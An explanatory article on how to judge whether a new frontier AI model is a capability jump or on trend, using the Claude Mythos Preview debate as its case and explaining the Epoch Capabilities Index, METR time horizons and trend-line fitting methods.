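# Capability trends in frontier AI models: how to tell whether a new model is a sudden jump or on trend

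## What it means for a new model to be a jump

To measure how fast AI is improving, researchers score models on tests and order the scores by date. The resulting pattern is a capability trend, and people use it to judge whether a new model keeps to the pace of earlier ones or breaks from it. The models that matter most for this are frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability that any model had reached by their release date. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, release new ones several times a year.

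One such model, Claude Mythos Preview, set off a public dispute in April 2026. Anthropic announced it on April 7 and said it would not put the model on general sale. The launch post, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to eleven outside partners, including Apple and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software, so that they could repair such flaws before similar tools spread. Anthropic's technical report on the model, *System Card* (2026), described "a striking leap" in test scores over the company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

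Two weeks later the podcast host Derek Thompson called Mythos the biggest leap in three years on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for general capability that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many tests. But Miessler (2026) called it "just the next thing" in *Mythos is Just the New Normal*, and *How good is Mythos?*, published in May, put the model only one to two months ahead of the past trend.

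These people disagree less than they seem to, and much of the quarrel came from using "jump" in several senses. Miessler granted that Mythos was one of the bigger steps, but wanted readers to expect steps like it at least a couple of times a year. Thompson's comparison probably rests on a chart in the system card, which plots Anthropic's own variant of the index. Anthropic renamed that variant the day after the launch to keep readers from confusing it with the index, and the table that Epoch AI publishes with its trend line has no entry for Mythos Preview.

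### Tiers, tests and dates

Anthropic sells its models in tiers, which differ in size and price. Since 2024 the tiers had been, from smallest to largest, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (van Weelie, 2026) places the new Mythos tier above Opus. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Claude Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model available to the public, was released on June 9 at $10 and $50. Larger models tend to score higher than smaller ones of the same age, so the first model in a larger tier should score well for its release date. But a company can give any model a new tier name and a higher price, so whether a model is a jump depends on its scores.

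Those scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They let people compare models that different companies built in different years. CyberGym, for example, has 1,507 tasks. In each one, the model gets a short description of a known flaw in real open-source software and has to reproduce the flaw. The score is the share of tasks the model completes with one try at each. Anthropic reported 0.83 for Mythos Preview and 0.67 for Opus 4.6.

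The two scores alone can't show whether that is a big gain. Sixteen points in the two months between the releases might be ordinary or might be a year's worth of progress, depending on how quickly earlier models had been improving. Researchers therefore plot scores against release dates, draw a line through the past models, and extend it to the date of the new one. *How good is Mythos?* does this for CyberGym, and the Mythos score lands almost exactly on the line, so its gain on this test is about what the earlier trend predicted.

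A benchmark can hide progress once it is saturated, meaning that the best models score so near the achievable maximum that it no longer separates them. The maximum is often below 100% because some questions are faulty. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing earns 25%. The best model of 2020 scored 43.9%, and GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023. Scores then rose only to 88.7% in 2024 and 90.2% in 2025, with GPT-4.1. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 are less than four points apart on MMLU but 11 points apart on the ECI, or nearly two years of progress at the pace of the time.

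A saturated test hides jumps because even a far better model can gain only a point or two. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is also essentially saturated. If so, the on-trend result is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which is the main reason for combining many of them into an index.

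Whether a model looks like a jump also depends on which date is used for it. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, the company announced the model on April 7, and the public could use a model of that class from June 9. The first and last of these dates are fifteen weeks apart, while the lead that *How good is Mythos?* is trying to measure is one to two months. The essay uses the general release date for every other model, but the announcement date for Mythos Preview, which had no general release. Plotting Mythos Preview a couple of months later would erase its lead.

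### Four claims in one word

On the chart, a straight line rises through the past models, and a dot at the right-hand edge marks the new one. Someone who argues about whether the new model is a jump may be making any of four claims.

The mildest case is that the model is **on trend**, meaning its dot lies on the extended line or close enough that ordinary scatter explains the difference. An on-trend model can still set a record, since each new frontier model normally does when the line is rising. It can also be well above the last frontier model if a long time has passed between them.

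Calling a new model a **one-off jump** means that it scores clearly above the trend line and that later models improve at the old rate from this higher level. On a chart, this looks like two parallel lines with a step between them.

In an **acceleration**, the trend line becomes steeper and stays steeper, so models improve more per year than they did before. The first model after that may be only a little above the old line, because little time has passed since the trend changed. The gap then widens with each release.

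On the day a model comes out, a one-time step above the trend and a bend to a steeper trend can look identical, because there is only one point above the line and no later models to compare it with. Anthropic's measurements bent upward at Mythos Preview, but the company said that "we do not know if this trend will continue with future models". Todd's title, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is a question for the same reason.

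The remaining claim is that there is a **threshold effect**, meaning that the model's general skill is on trend but has passed the point at which it can do something earlier models could not, such as turning a software flaw into a working attack. The same model can therefore sit on the trend line in a chart of general skill and far above it in a chart of how often each model completes the attack, where earlier models all score near zero.

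### Claims that hold together

The claims are about different features of the chart, so some of them can be true together. A one-off jump can coincide with an acceleration, as happened with reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI released the first of these in September 2024. Epoch AI compared several ways of fitting the record since 2023, and on three of its four measures the best fit was two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line started higher and climbed two to three times as fast.

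The step is visible in Epoch AI's public table. The best score in June 2024 was 130.0, by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Twelve weeks later o1-mini, one of the first two reasoning models, reached 136.6. Models without reasoning had been gaining about 6 points a year, so the step equaled roughly a year of progress at the old pace, though the newer score has a margin of error of a few points. The bend came after the step, and the best score has since risen by about 14 points a year.

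A model can be on trend and still produce a threshold effect, and several commentators took this view of Mythos. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, Fox describes gains in general performance "at least in line with the historical trend" and a "dangerous threshold effect" in computer security. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi combines three of the claims. He argues that Mythos was not a trend break given its greater size and the time that had passed, that being able to build models of that size again amounted to a trend break, and that Mythos's hacking skills had crossed into "quite scary" territory. These claims are consistent, but readers who skim them for a yes or no will find whichever answer they hoped for.

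A model can be on trend in general and far ahead in one field. If an index were a plain average over ten fields, a new model that was seven months ahead of trend in one field and exactly on trend in the other nine would appear less than a month ahead. Something like this seems to have happened with Mythos Preview. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into an index and found the model about seven months ahead of trend on it, while *How good is Mythos?* estimates that the model is one to two months ahead in general capability. It can therefore be fair to call Mythos either "roughly on trend" or "a leap", as long as it is clear which measure is meant.

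Whether a model is a jump also depends on which trend it is compared with. When a company that has trailed its rivals catches up, its new model will score far above the company's past models but close to the industry trend.

### What hangs on the answer

In practice, the claims differ in what they imply about later models. Starting from the ECI's rate of 14 points a year, the table compares how many months models would take to reach some level well above today's line in three cases. In the first, the old line continues. In the second, a model arrives 7 points above the line and later progress runs parallel to it. In the third, the line becomes twice as steep, with no step. The 7 points and the doubling are made-up values, chosen for easy arithmetic.

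| Level to reach, in points above today's line | Old line continues | One-off jump of 7 points | Line twice as steep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 12 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 28 | 24 months | 18 months | 12 months |
| 56 | 48 months | 42 months | 24 months |

The jump and the steeper line put the nearest level at the same date, so they are hard to tell apart early on. The one-off jump brings every level forward by the same six months, while the steeper line halves every wait, so more distant levels move forward by more. A government writing a law that will need two years to take effect can absorb a one-off loss of six months, but it can't plan in the same way if every wait has halved.

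When a developer holds a model back, the model's distance above the trend line also measures the head start for people with early access. The usual unit is months ahead of trend, the time between a model's release and the date when the trend line would reach its score. If Mythos Preview was one or two months ahead, defenders with early access had until about June 2026 before an ordinary new model would be expected to match it. If it was seven months ahead in computer security, they had until about November. These estimates are for the best models available at the time. Freely downloadable models would take longer to match it, and Fox guesses one to two years.

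METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and reported in November 2026 that the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that the publicly released models alone could still be explained by a one-time jump at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress, but that the unreleased models rule this out. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the pace matters because it "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase", in a response carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

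Even if a new model is only on trend, that offers limited reassurance, because the trend was already steep. In April, Anthropic expected frontier models to improve substantially within months, while securing the world's software might take years. Fox makes the same point about the whole debate, arguing that if an advance like Mythos is on trend, that mostly shows how steep the trend is.

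## How a capabilities index puts different tests on one scale

A trend line that covers several years needs one measure that works for both the oldest and newest models on the chart. No single benchmark can do this, because the newest models all score near the maximum on easy tests and the oldest all score near zero on very hard ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, points out that OpenAI's first two language models, GPT and GPT-2, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable.

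When a test saturates, researchers write a harder one, but scores on the old test can't be converted into scores on the new one. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an example. Humanity's Last Exam, a harder successor to MMLU, came out in early 2025, and the best model scored 13.4% on it. By April 2026 the record was 44.7%. Nobody can put these scores on the same scale as the 90% that models were getting on MMLU, because nobody knows how much harder the new questions are.

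Companies and outside testers also run each model on only some of the tests. Ho and colleagues gathered 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of what a full table would hold.

### From a score to an ability

Examiners have the same problem when students sit different papers, and they often solve it with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. It assigns each student an ability and each question a difficulty, both on one scale, and estimates them from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Epoch AI applies the same formula to models and benchmarks:

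predicted score = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, which becomes its ECI score, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's discrimination, or slope. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a share between 0 and 1, following an S-shaped curve. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A stronger model should score higher, with shrinking gains as it nears 100%.

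The slope sets how quickly the score climbs around the 50% mark. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At an ECI of 150, the predictions are 59% and 72%. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI separates models of similar strength better but saturates sooner.

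Examiners apply the formula to single questions, but Ho and colleagues apply it to whole benchmarks because many companies publish only an overall score. As a result, splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entering them separately would make it count roughly twice as much, even though the questions and answers were the same.

### Two models with one test in common

In an invented example, models A and B both took the middle of three tests. Only A took the easy test, and only B took the hard one. To keep the arithmetic short, every test has a slope of 0.1 and the middle test has a difficulty of 140.

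| | Easy test | Middle test | Hard test | Plain average | Ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 62% | 38% | not taken | 50% | 135 |
| Model B | not taken | 55% | 31% | 43% | 142 |

Model A has the better average, but it took the easier pair of tests. Both models took the middle test, so their scores on it can be compared fairly. Solving the formula for ability gives θ = b + ln(p/(1 − p))/a, where p is the score and ln is the natural logarithm. For A, ln(0.38/0.62) is −0.49, and dividing by 0.1 gives −4.9, so A's ability is 4.9 points below the test's difficulty, or about 135. For B, ln(0.55/0.45) is 0.20, so its ability is about 142. B is about 7 points ahead, or about half a year of progress at the ECI's recent rate of 14 points a year.

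The same step then places the other two tests. A scored 62% on the easy test, which puts that test 4.9 points below A, at 130. B scored 31% on the hard test, which puts that test 8 points above B, at 150. The two tests are now 20 points apart on the same scale, although no model took both. A third model that took only the hard test and scored 60% would land at 154, and we could compare it with A even though the two never took the same test.

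This scale is vulnerable because it depends on a single link. If B had scored 65% on the middle test after a lucky run, its ability would have risen by 4 points, and the hard test and the third model would have moved up with it. That would have added more than three months of apparent progress to everything on that side of the link.

The example also has four unknowns (two abilities and two difficulties) and exactly four scores, so no score is left over to check the answer. By contrast, the fit by Ho and colleagues has 253 unknowns and more than five times as many scores, and most tests have scores from many models. Once scores from a dozen other models have fixed the difficulty of the hard test, B's 31% on it becomes separate evidence about B, and the comparison no longer depends on the middle test alone.

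### Fitting, anchoring and uncertainty

No single set of values matches so many scores exactly. Ho and colleagues started every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A standard program then adjusted all of them together to make the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores as small as possible, with a mild penalty to discourage extreme values.

Epoch AI now runs a Bayesian version, which estimates the range of values that fit the scores reasonably well. The program draws at least 4,000 sets of abilities, difficulties and slopes, and sets that fit the data better appear more often. A model's ECI is its average ability across the draws, and the published interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The method also estimates how noisy each benchmark is and assumes less noise near the ends of the scale. For example, a test has 60% as much noise at an expected score of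 90% as at 50%.

The data don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit, so researchers have to choose them. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between them. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope also changes no prediction. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Those two scores therefore have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Because the zero point is arbitrary, the scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

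The intervals around index scores are wide compared with the differences people argue about. The table in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, a score of 153.99, with an interval from 151.54 to 158.38. The interval spans nearly 7 points, or about half a year of progress. It extends further above the score than below it, probably because few tests were hard enough to show the limit of the model's ability.

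To enter the index, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% after rescaling. Outsiders can't easily test a model that its developer holds back, which may be why Mythos Preview has no entry. Epoch AI fits all the data together, so new results can slightly shift an older model's score even when nobody has tested that model again.

The published interval is calculated on the assumption that the formula is right, including its premise that one number can describe a model. The premise holds up fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the fitted formula accounted for 71% of the variation on average. But Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, where models have to work out where a photo was taken. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A model that is especially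 strong in one area can therefore lead in that area despite a modest ECI.

### Anthropic's version of the index

For the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic started from Epoch AI's code and changed the data. Its version, the AECI, covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public dataset. It uses hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own, while the public index uses 41. Anthropic counts each setting of a model, such as with or without written reasoning, as a separate model, and uses the best setting when it draws the trend.

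To get the error bars, Anthropic refitted the whole index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reported the range that held the middle 95% of the results. This range shows how much a model's score depends on which tests are in the collection. It can't reveal a bias that runs through the whole collection, because every sample is drawn from it. Anthropic names benchmark selection as its greatest uncertainty and says that a different reasonable choice could strengthen or weaken Mythos Preview's result.

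The more basic limit of the AECI is a weak link like the one in the worked example. Anthropic's models have mostly internal scores, other companies' models have mostly public ones, and only a few models and tests appear on both sides. If the few shared tests happen to suit Claude models, every Claude model moves up relative to every outside model. Comparisons between Claude models are less affected because those models share many internal tests. AECI scores also can't be compared directly with public ECI scores, because the two indexes define ability with different mixes of tests and only the small overlap connects them.

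The index included hundreds of benchmarks, but most were easier than Mythos Preview's level, so they gave little information about how far above them the model was. Its score therefore had large error bars, which more easy tests wouldn't have narrowed.

### The time horizon

The other main measure, METR's time horizon, has units that are easier to grasp. It is the length of task, in terms of how long it takes a person, that a model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and put the time horizon of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 at about 110 minutes.

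METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires experienced professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and for each task it takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For tasks without reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates. Each model attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from how long a task takes humans, and finds the human time at which that chance is 50%.

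METR's formula is nearly the same as the ECI's, with human time in place of difficulty. Because these times come from people, METR does not have to infer difficulty from the models' results. The two measures agree fairly closely. When Ho and colleagues used their index to predict the logarithm of the time horizon, it accounted for 85% of the variation.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average, and a model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so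 someone who knew the code well would need less time.

Time horizon estimates become noisier as a model nears the hardest tasks. Lee reports that METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. To find where a model's success falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so its interval extends much further above the estimate than below it. METR (2026) estimates that horizons have doubled about every 131 days for models released since 2023. At that rate, the interval covers about 16 months of progress.

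Joel Becker of METR told Lee that the estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 14 and a half hours, and that adding or removing a single task could have moved it to 8 or 20 hours. The 14-and-a-half-hour figure probably dates from before March 3, when METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure.

Adding tasks can change a model's estimated horizon even when the model stays the same. In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the others. With the new collection, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Most of the new horizon estimates lay within the old intervals.

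Longer tasks also cost more. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks off for it. On May 8, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its page, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

METR has since changed some of the tasks it uses to measure time horizons. On November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new collection includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially,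 but the results were worse where success depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The longer tasks let METR measure longer horizons, but the horizon still describes work that a program can check better than it describes work that needs judgment.

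### Are equal steps on the scale equal steps in ability?

Both measures can rank models, but a bend in the trend line shows acceleration only if ten points at the bottom of the scale represent as much progress as ten at the top. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI meets this condition. Degrees Celsius do, since a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is as much warming as a rise from 20 to 30. The spacing of the ECI comes instead from the logistic curve the researchers chose, on which a gain from 50% to 73% on a test counts as much as a gain from 73% to 88%. A curve of another shape would space the models differently and could make a straight trend bend.

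Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line with flat ends, and it fitted about as well as the logistic curve, so the data do not show which curve is right. They read the similar fit as a sign that the method is robust. It also supports Lewis's point, although Lewis grants that a new curve would mostly change the small gaps between neighboring models, not the broad picture.

Progress looks like a fairly straight line on the ECI but like an explosion when measured in hours of human work. Lewis gives the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 as 293 and 719 minutes. The size of that gain depends on what we count as equal steps in ability. If equal numbers of minutes were equal steps, the gain would exceed all previous progress in AI. If equal doublings were equal steps, it would be 1.3 doublings, which is large for one release but not extraordinary.

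Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but concedes that other things people care about need not rise in proportion to it. When the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon.

A stronger reply is that some conclusions hold under any smooth stretching of the scale. The time one company takes to match another's model depends only on the order of the scores. Extending a trend line by a month or two is also fairly safe, because any smooth stretching is nearly linear over so short a distance. A sudden change of pace would also still show. If progress doubled in speed on a particular day, stretching the scale would multiply the speeds just before and just after that day by the same factor, so the speed would still double.

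But stretching the scale more at higher scores can create or remove a gradual bend, so the objection is most serious for comparisons of slopes across many years. With only a few record-setting models a year, it can also be hard to tell a sudden change from a gradual one.

### Tests chosen with the models in view

The reply assumes that the scale is smooth, but the scale could have a kink. Test designers want tests that distinguish current models, and Epoch AI prefers benchmarks that are unsaturated and widely used, so the mix of tests changes as models improve. Many new tests appeared from 2024 onward, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Reasoning models, which were best at those same things, arrived at the same time. Lewis argues that the newer tests may have tilted the index toward the new models' strengths and produced part of the acceleration that Epoch AI dates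 to April 2024. The newer benchmarks also have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones.

Lewis suspects a similar problem in METR's collection, which joins a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones. Progress there appears to speed up near the join. If the join causes this apparent speedup, the two measures share a flaw, and their agreement about 2024 is weaker evidence than it seems. Lewis calls this explanation consistent with the data but far from conclusive.

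A steep test, on which a small gain in ability produces a large gain in score, does not inflate the index by itself, because the formula gives each benchmark its own slope. But this correction works only if every benchmark follows a curve of the same basic shape, so the first objection applies here too.

Ho and colleagues tested in two ways whether their choice of benchmarks affected the result. In one test, they dropped a random group of benchmarks and refitted the index, repeating this 100 times. The median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year on their original scale, compared with 0.55 for the full set, so a few odd benchmarks don't drive the result. This does little to answer Lewis's argument, because if the whole collection drifted toward reasoning, a random part of it would have drifted too.

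In the other test, Ho and colleagues looked for signs that companies train their models to do well on particular benchmarks or publish only their favorable scores. They compared benchmarks that AI companies had reported with benchmarks that no company had. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, equivalent to between two and three months of progress, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large. Epoch AI also runs some tests itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether or not they are favorable.

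Using one unchanged test for every model avoids the problem of a changing collection of tests. WeirdML is such a test, and Lewis notes that it shows no acceleration in 2024. But it is narrow and has a shallow slope, so noise could hide a modest change of pace.

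## How a trend line is fitted and where it bends

After scoring the models, an analyst has to decide which ones to include in the trend line, how far back to start, what kind of curve to use and how to check the fit. These decisions can change the slope enough to make an acceleration appear or hide one.

The horizontal axis is nearly always the release date, which serves as a proxy for the causes of progress, such as larger training runs and better methods. Release dates also predict scores fairly well. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicted frontier models' scores on six benchmarks from release dates and, separately, from training computation. With the best method, the typical error was about 8 points out of 100 using dates and 10.5 using computation.

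### Which models count

Companies release many small, cheap models that nobody expects to lead. A line through every release would describe the average model, but claims about jumps concern the best ones, so most analysts fit the line only to models that set records. Pimpale and colleagues count a model as a frontier point if no earlier model scored higher.

Epoch AI tried that and three alternatives in its April 2026 study, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* The first keeps the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and drops minor variants. The second uses the best score available on each day, so a record counts for as long as it stands. The third also uses daily scores, but it draws a sloping line from each record to the next instead of keeping the score flat between them.

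An invented example shows how much this matters. Six models come out over two years, and two of them are expensive "Pro" variants.

| Month | Model | Score | Record-setter? | Numbered release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | One | 100 | yes | yes |
| 6 | Two | 104 | yes | yes |
| 12 | Three | 108 | yes | yes |
| 15 | Three Pro | 114 | yes | no |
| 18 | Four | 112 | no | yes |
| 24 | Four Pro | 122 | yes | no |

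The usual way to draw the line is least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical gaps to the points. With t for the date, y for the score and bars for averages, its slope is

b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

For the five record-setters, the average date is month 11.4 and the average score is 109.6. The two sums are 310.8 and 331.2, so the slope is 0.94 points a month, or 11.3 a year. The four numbered releases lie exactly on a line that rises 8 points a year. Fitting the best score available in each month gives 10.0 points a year, because Three Pro's 114 remains the best score for nine months and that flat stretch lowers the slope. Someone who measured the old pace on numbered releases and the new pace on record-setters could report a 40% acceleration that came entirely from changing which models were counted.

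The formula also gives more weight to points far from the average date. Four Pro alone contributes half of the sum in the numerator. On a real chart, the newest model is usually the one in dispute, and it strongly affects the line it is being compared with.

A second problem with record-setters is that they come in bunches. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* (2026). After Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. A list of record-setters therefore has few early points and many late ones, and a fit that counts each one equally mostly describes the recent past. Epoch AI added its sloping daily version because more frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress.

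A trend line fitted only to record-setting models also leaves out the time since the last record. In the data Epoch AI used for its September 2026 update, Claude Fable 5 set the record of 162.5 on June 9, and no model had beaten it by September 1. Epoch AI's trend line would have risen about 3 points over those twelve weeks. Fitting the line to the best score on each day would include that time.

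### Which years count

The choice of period matters even more for METR's time horizon. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January 2026 revision of the measure, reports that horizons doubled every 7 months over the long run, which is growth by a factor of about 3.3 a year. They doubled every 4 months for models from 2024 and 2025, a factor of 8 a year, and every 3 months for models from 2025 alone, a factor of 16 a year.

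A trend line fitted to a short period shows a change of pace sooner but rests on fewer models. METR first noted a possible speedup in 2025, based on only six models. A line fitted to a long period has a steadier slope, but if the pace has changed, that slope falls between the old pace and the new one.

The starting model can affect the measured pace as much as the length of the period does. In the longer version of the ECI that Epoch AI built for *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130.0 in June 2024. Measured from GPT-4, which scored 125.8 in March 2023, the pace is 3.3 points a year. Measured from GPT-3.5, a year before GPT-4, it is 5.0, and from GLaM, a Google model that led the table in December 2021, it is 8.3. GPT-4 was unusually strong for its date, so a trend that starts there begins with a nearly flat year, which makes later progress look fast by comparison.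 The older scores are uncertain, though. GPT-3.5's interval runs from 104 to 122, and Epoch AI advises caution with anything before 2023.

### Which curve

A straight line assumes a constant pace. The April study compared it with seven alternatives, listed here roughly from slowest to fastest implied growth. In the formulas, y is the score, t is years since the first model, and the other letters are constants estimated in the fit.

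| Curve | Formula | What it assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | y = a + bt | A constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Two separate straight lines | Reasoning models have their own level and pace |
| Piecewise line | A straight line with at most one bend | The pace may change once |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | The pace rises, ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | The pace rises by the same amount each year |
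| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | The pace keeps rising, more steeply for a larger p |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | The pace eventually multiplies by a fixed factor each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | The score becomes infinite on date t₀ |

Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon, as METR does. A straight line then means a constant doubling time, and the exponential in the table means a doubling time that keeps getting shorter.

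Taking the logarithm changes how much each model affects the trend line. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* fits the logarithm of the time horizon by least squares, so an error of a factor of two counts the same for GPT-2, with its horizon of 2 seconds, as for o3, with 110 minutes. In a fit to plain minutes, GPT-2 would have almost no effect, and the last few models would almost entirely determine the curve.

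Closeness to the past scores is not enough to choose among the eight curves. A quadratic includes the straight line as a special case (c = 0), so it can always fit at least as well, even when the true pace is constant and the extra term fits only noise. One remedy is to penalize each additional number the fit can adjust. The other is to leave some of the data out of the fit and test how well each curve predicts it.

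### Testing a curve on later models

The April study fitted each curve to the early models only, used it to predict the scores of all the later ones, and recorded the errors. It then added the next model to the early group and repeated the process until the data ran out. This method, called expanding-window cross-validation, resembles real forecasting because each prediction uses only earlier scores. Pimpale and colleagues had used a coarser version a year earlier, sorting 38 models into four groups by date and predicting each later group from the ones before it.

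Epoch AI ran the test on four measures. Two were the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022, and METR's time horizon. Epoch AI built the other two with the same kind of formula that underlies the ECI. One combines several sets of mathematics problems, from competition questions to FrontierMath, and the other uses WeirdML. Each curve needed at least four or five early points, so the predictions began from June 2024 for the ECI, January 2024 for the time horizon, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML.

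Epoch AI used the root mean square error, which squares the misses, averages them and takes the square root, so large misses count heavily. It computed this error for the next model and for all models within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose the six-month window in advance as its main measure, because a shorter window barely tests forecasting and a longer one would leave little data to check against.

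A curve may rank first by luck, so the study dropped one model at a time and checked whether the ranking changed. For the daily versions, it instead dropped a continuous stretch containing a tenth of the data. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials was grouped with it as a best performer. With 20 models or fewer, one such trial was enough. Epoch AI calls this an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

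The study found strong evidence that progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had sped up since 2023. The reasoning split did best on all three, and both conclusions held under all four ways of choosing models. Several of the rising curves also did well on each measure, though, so the study could not determine a growth rate.

On the WeirdML index, one straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and AI companies have not aimed their recent training at that kind of work. But the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the study could easily have missed a bend.

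Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to check. The three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. This makes those fields easy to train on with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones.

The study also does not isolate what caused the change. The label "reasoning model" covers three developments that began in the same few months: companies used more reinforcement learning, they used more computing power on each answer, and models wrote out their reasoning.

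The reasoning split also had the advantage of hindsight. Epoch AI chose the curves to compare in 2026, when everybody knew that reasoning models had mattered. A forecaster in June 2024 would have had no reason to include that curve. The test shows that two lines describe what happened better than one does, but it is weaker evidence about whether anybody could have forecast it. Pimpale and colleagues warned in early 2025 that their forecasts left out the new reasoning methods and might be too low.

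### Why the bend has several dates

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI looked for a bend in the ECI using data from December 2021 to December 2025. It kept only the 17 models that set a new record and fitted two straight lines that met at a breakpoint. It tried 5,000 breakpoint dates and chose April 8, 2024, which gave the smallest total squared gap between the lines and the scores. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, or 1.85 times as fast. Epoch AI's summary rounds this to a 90% acceleration.

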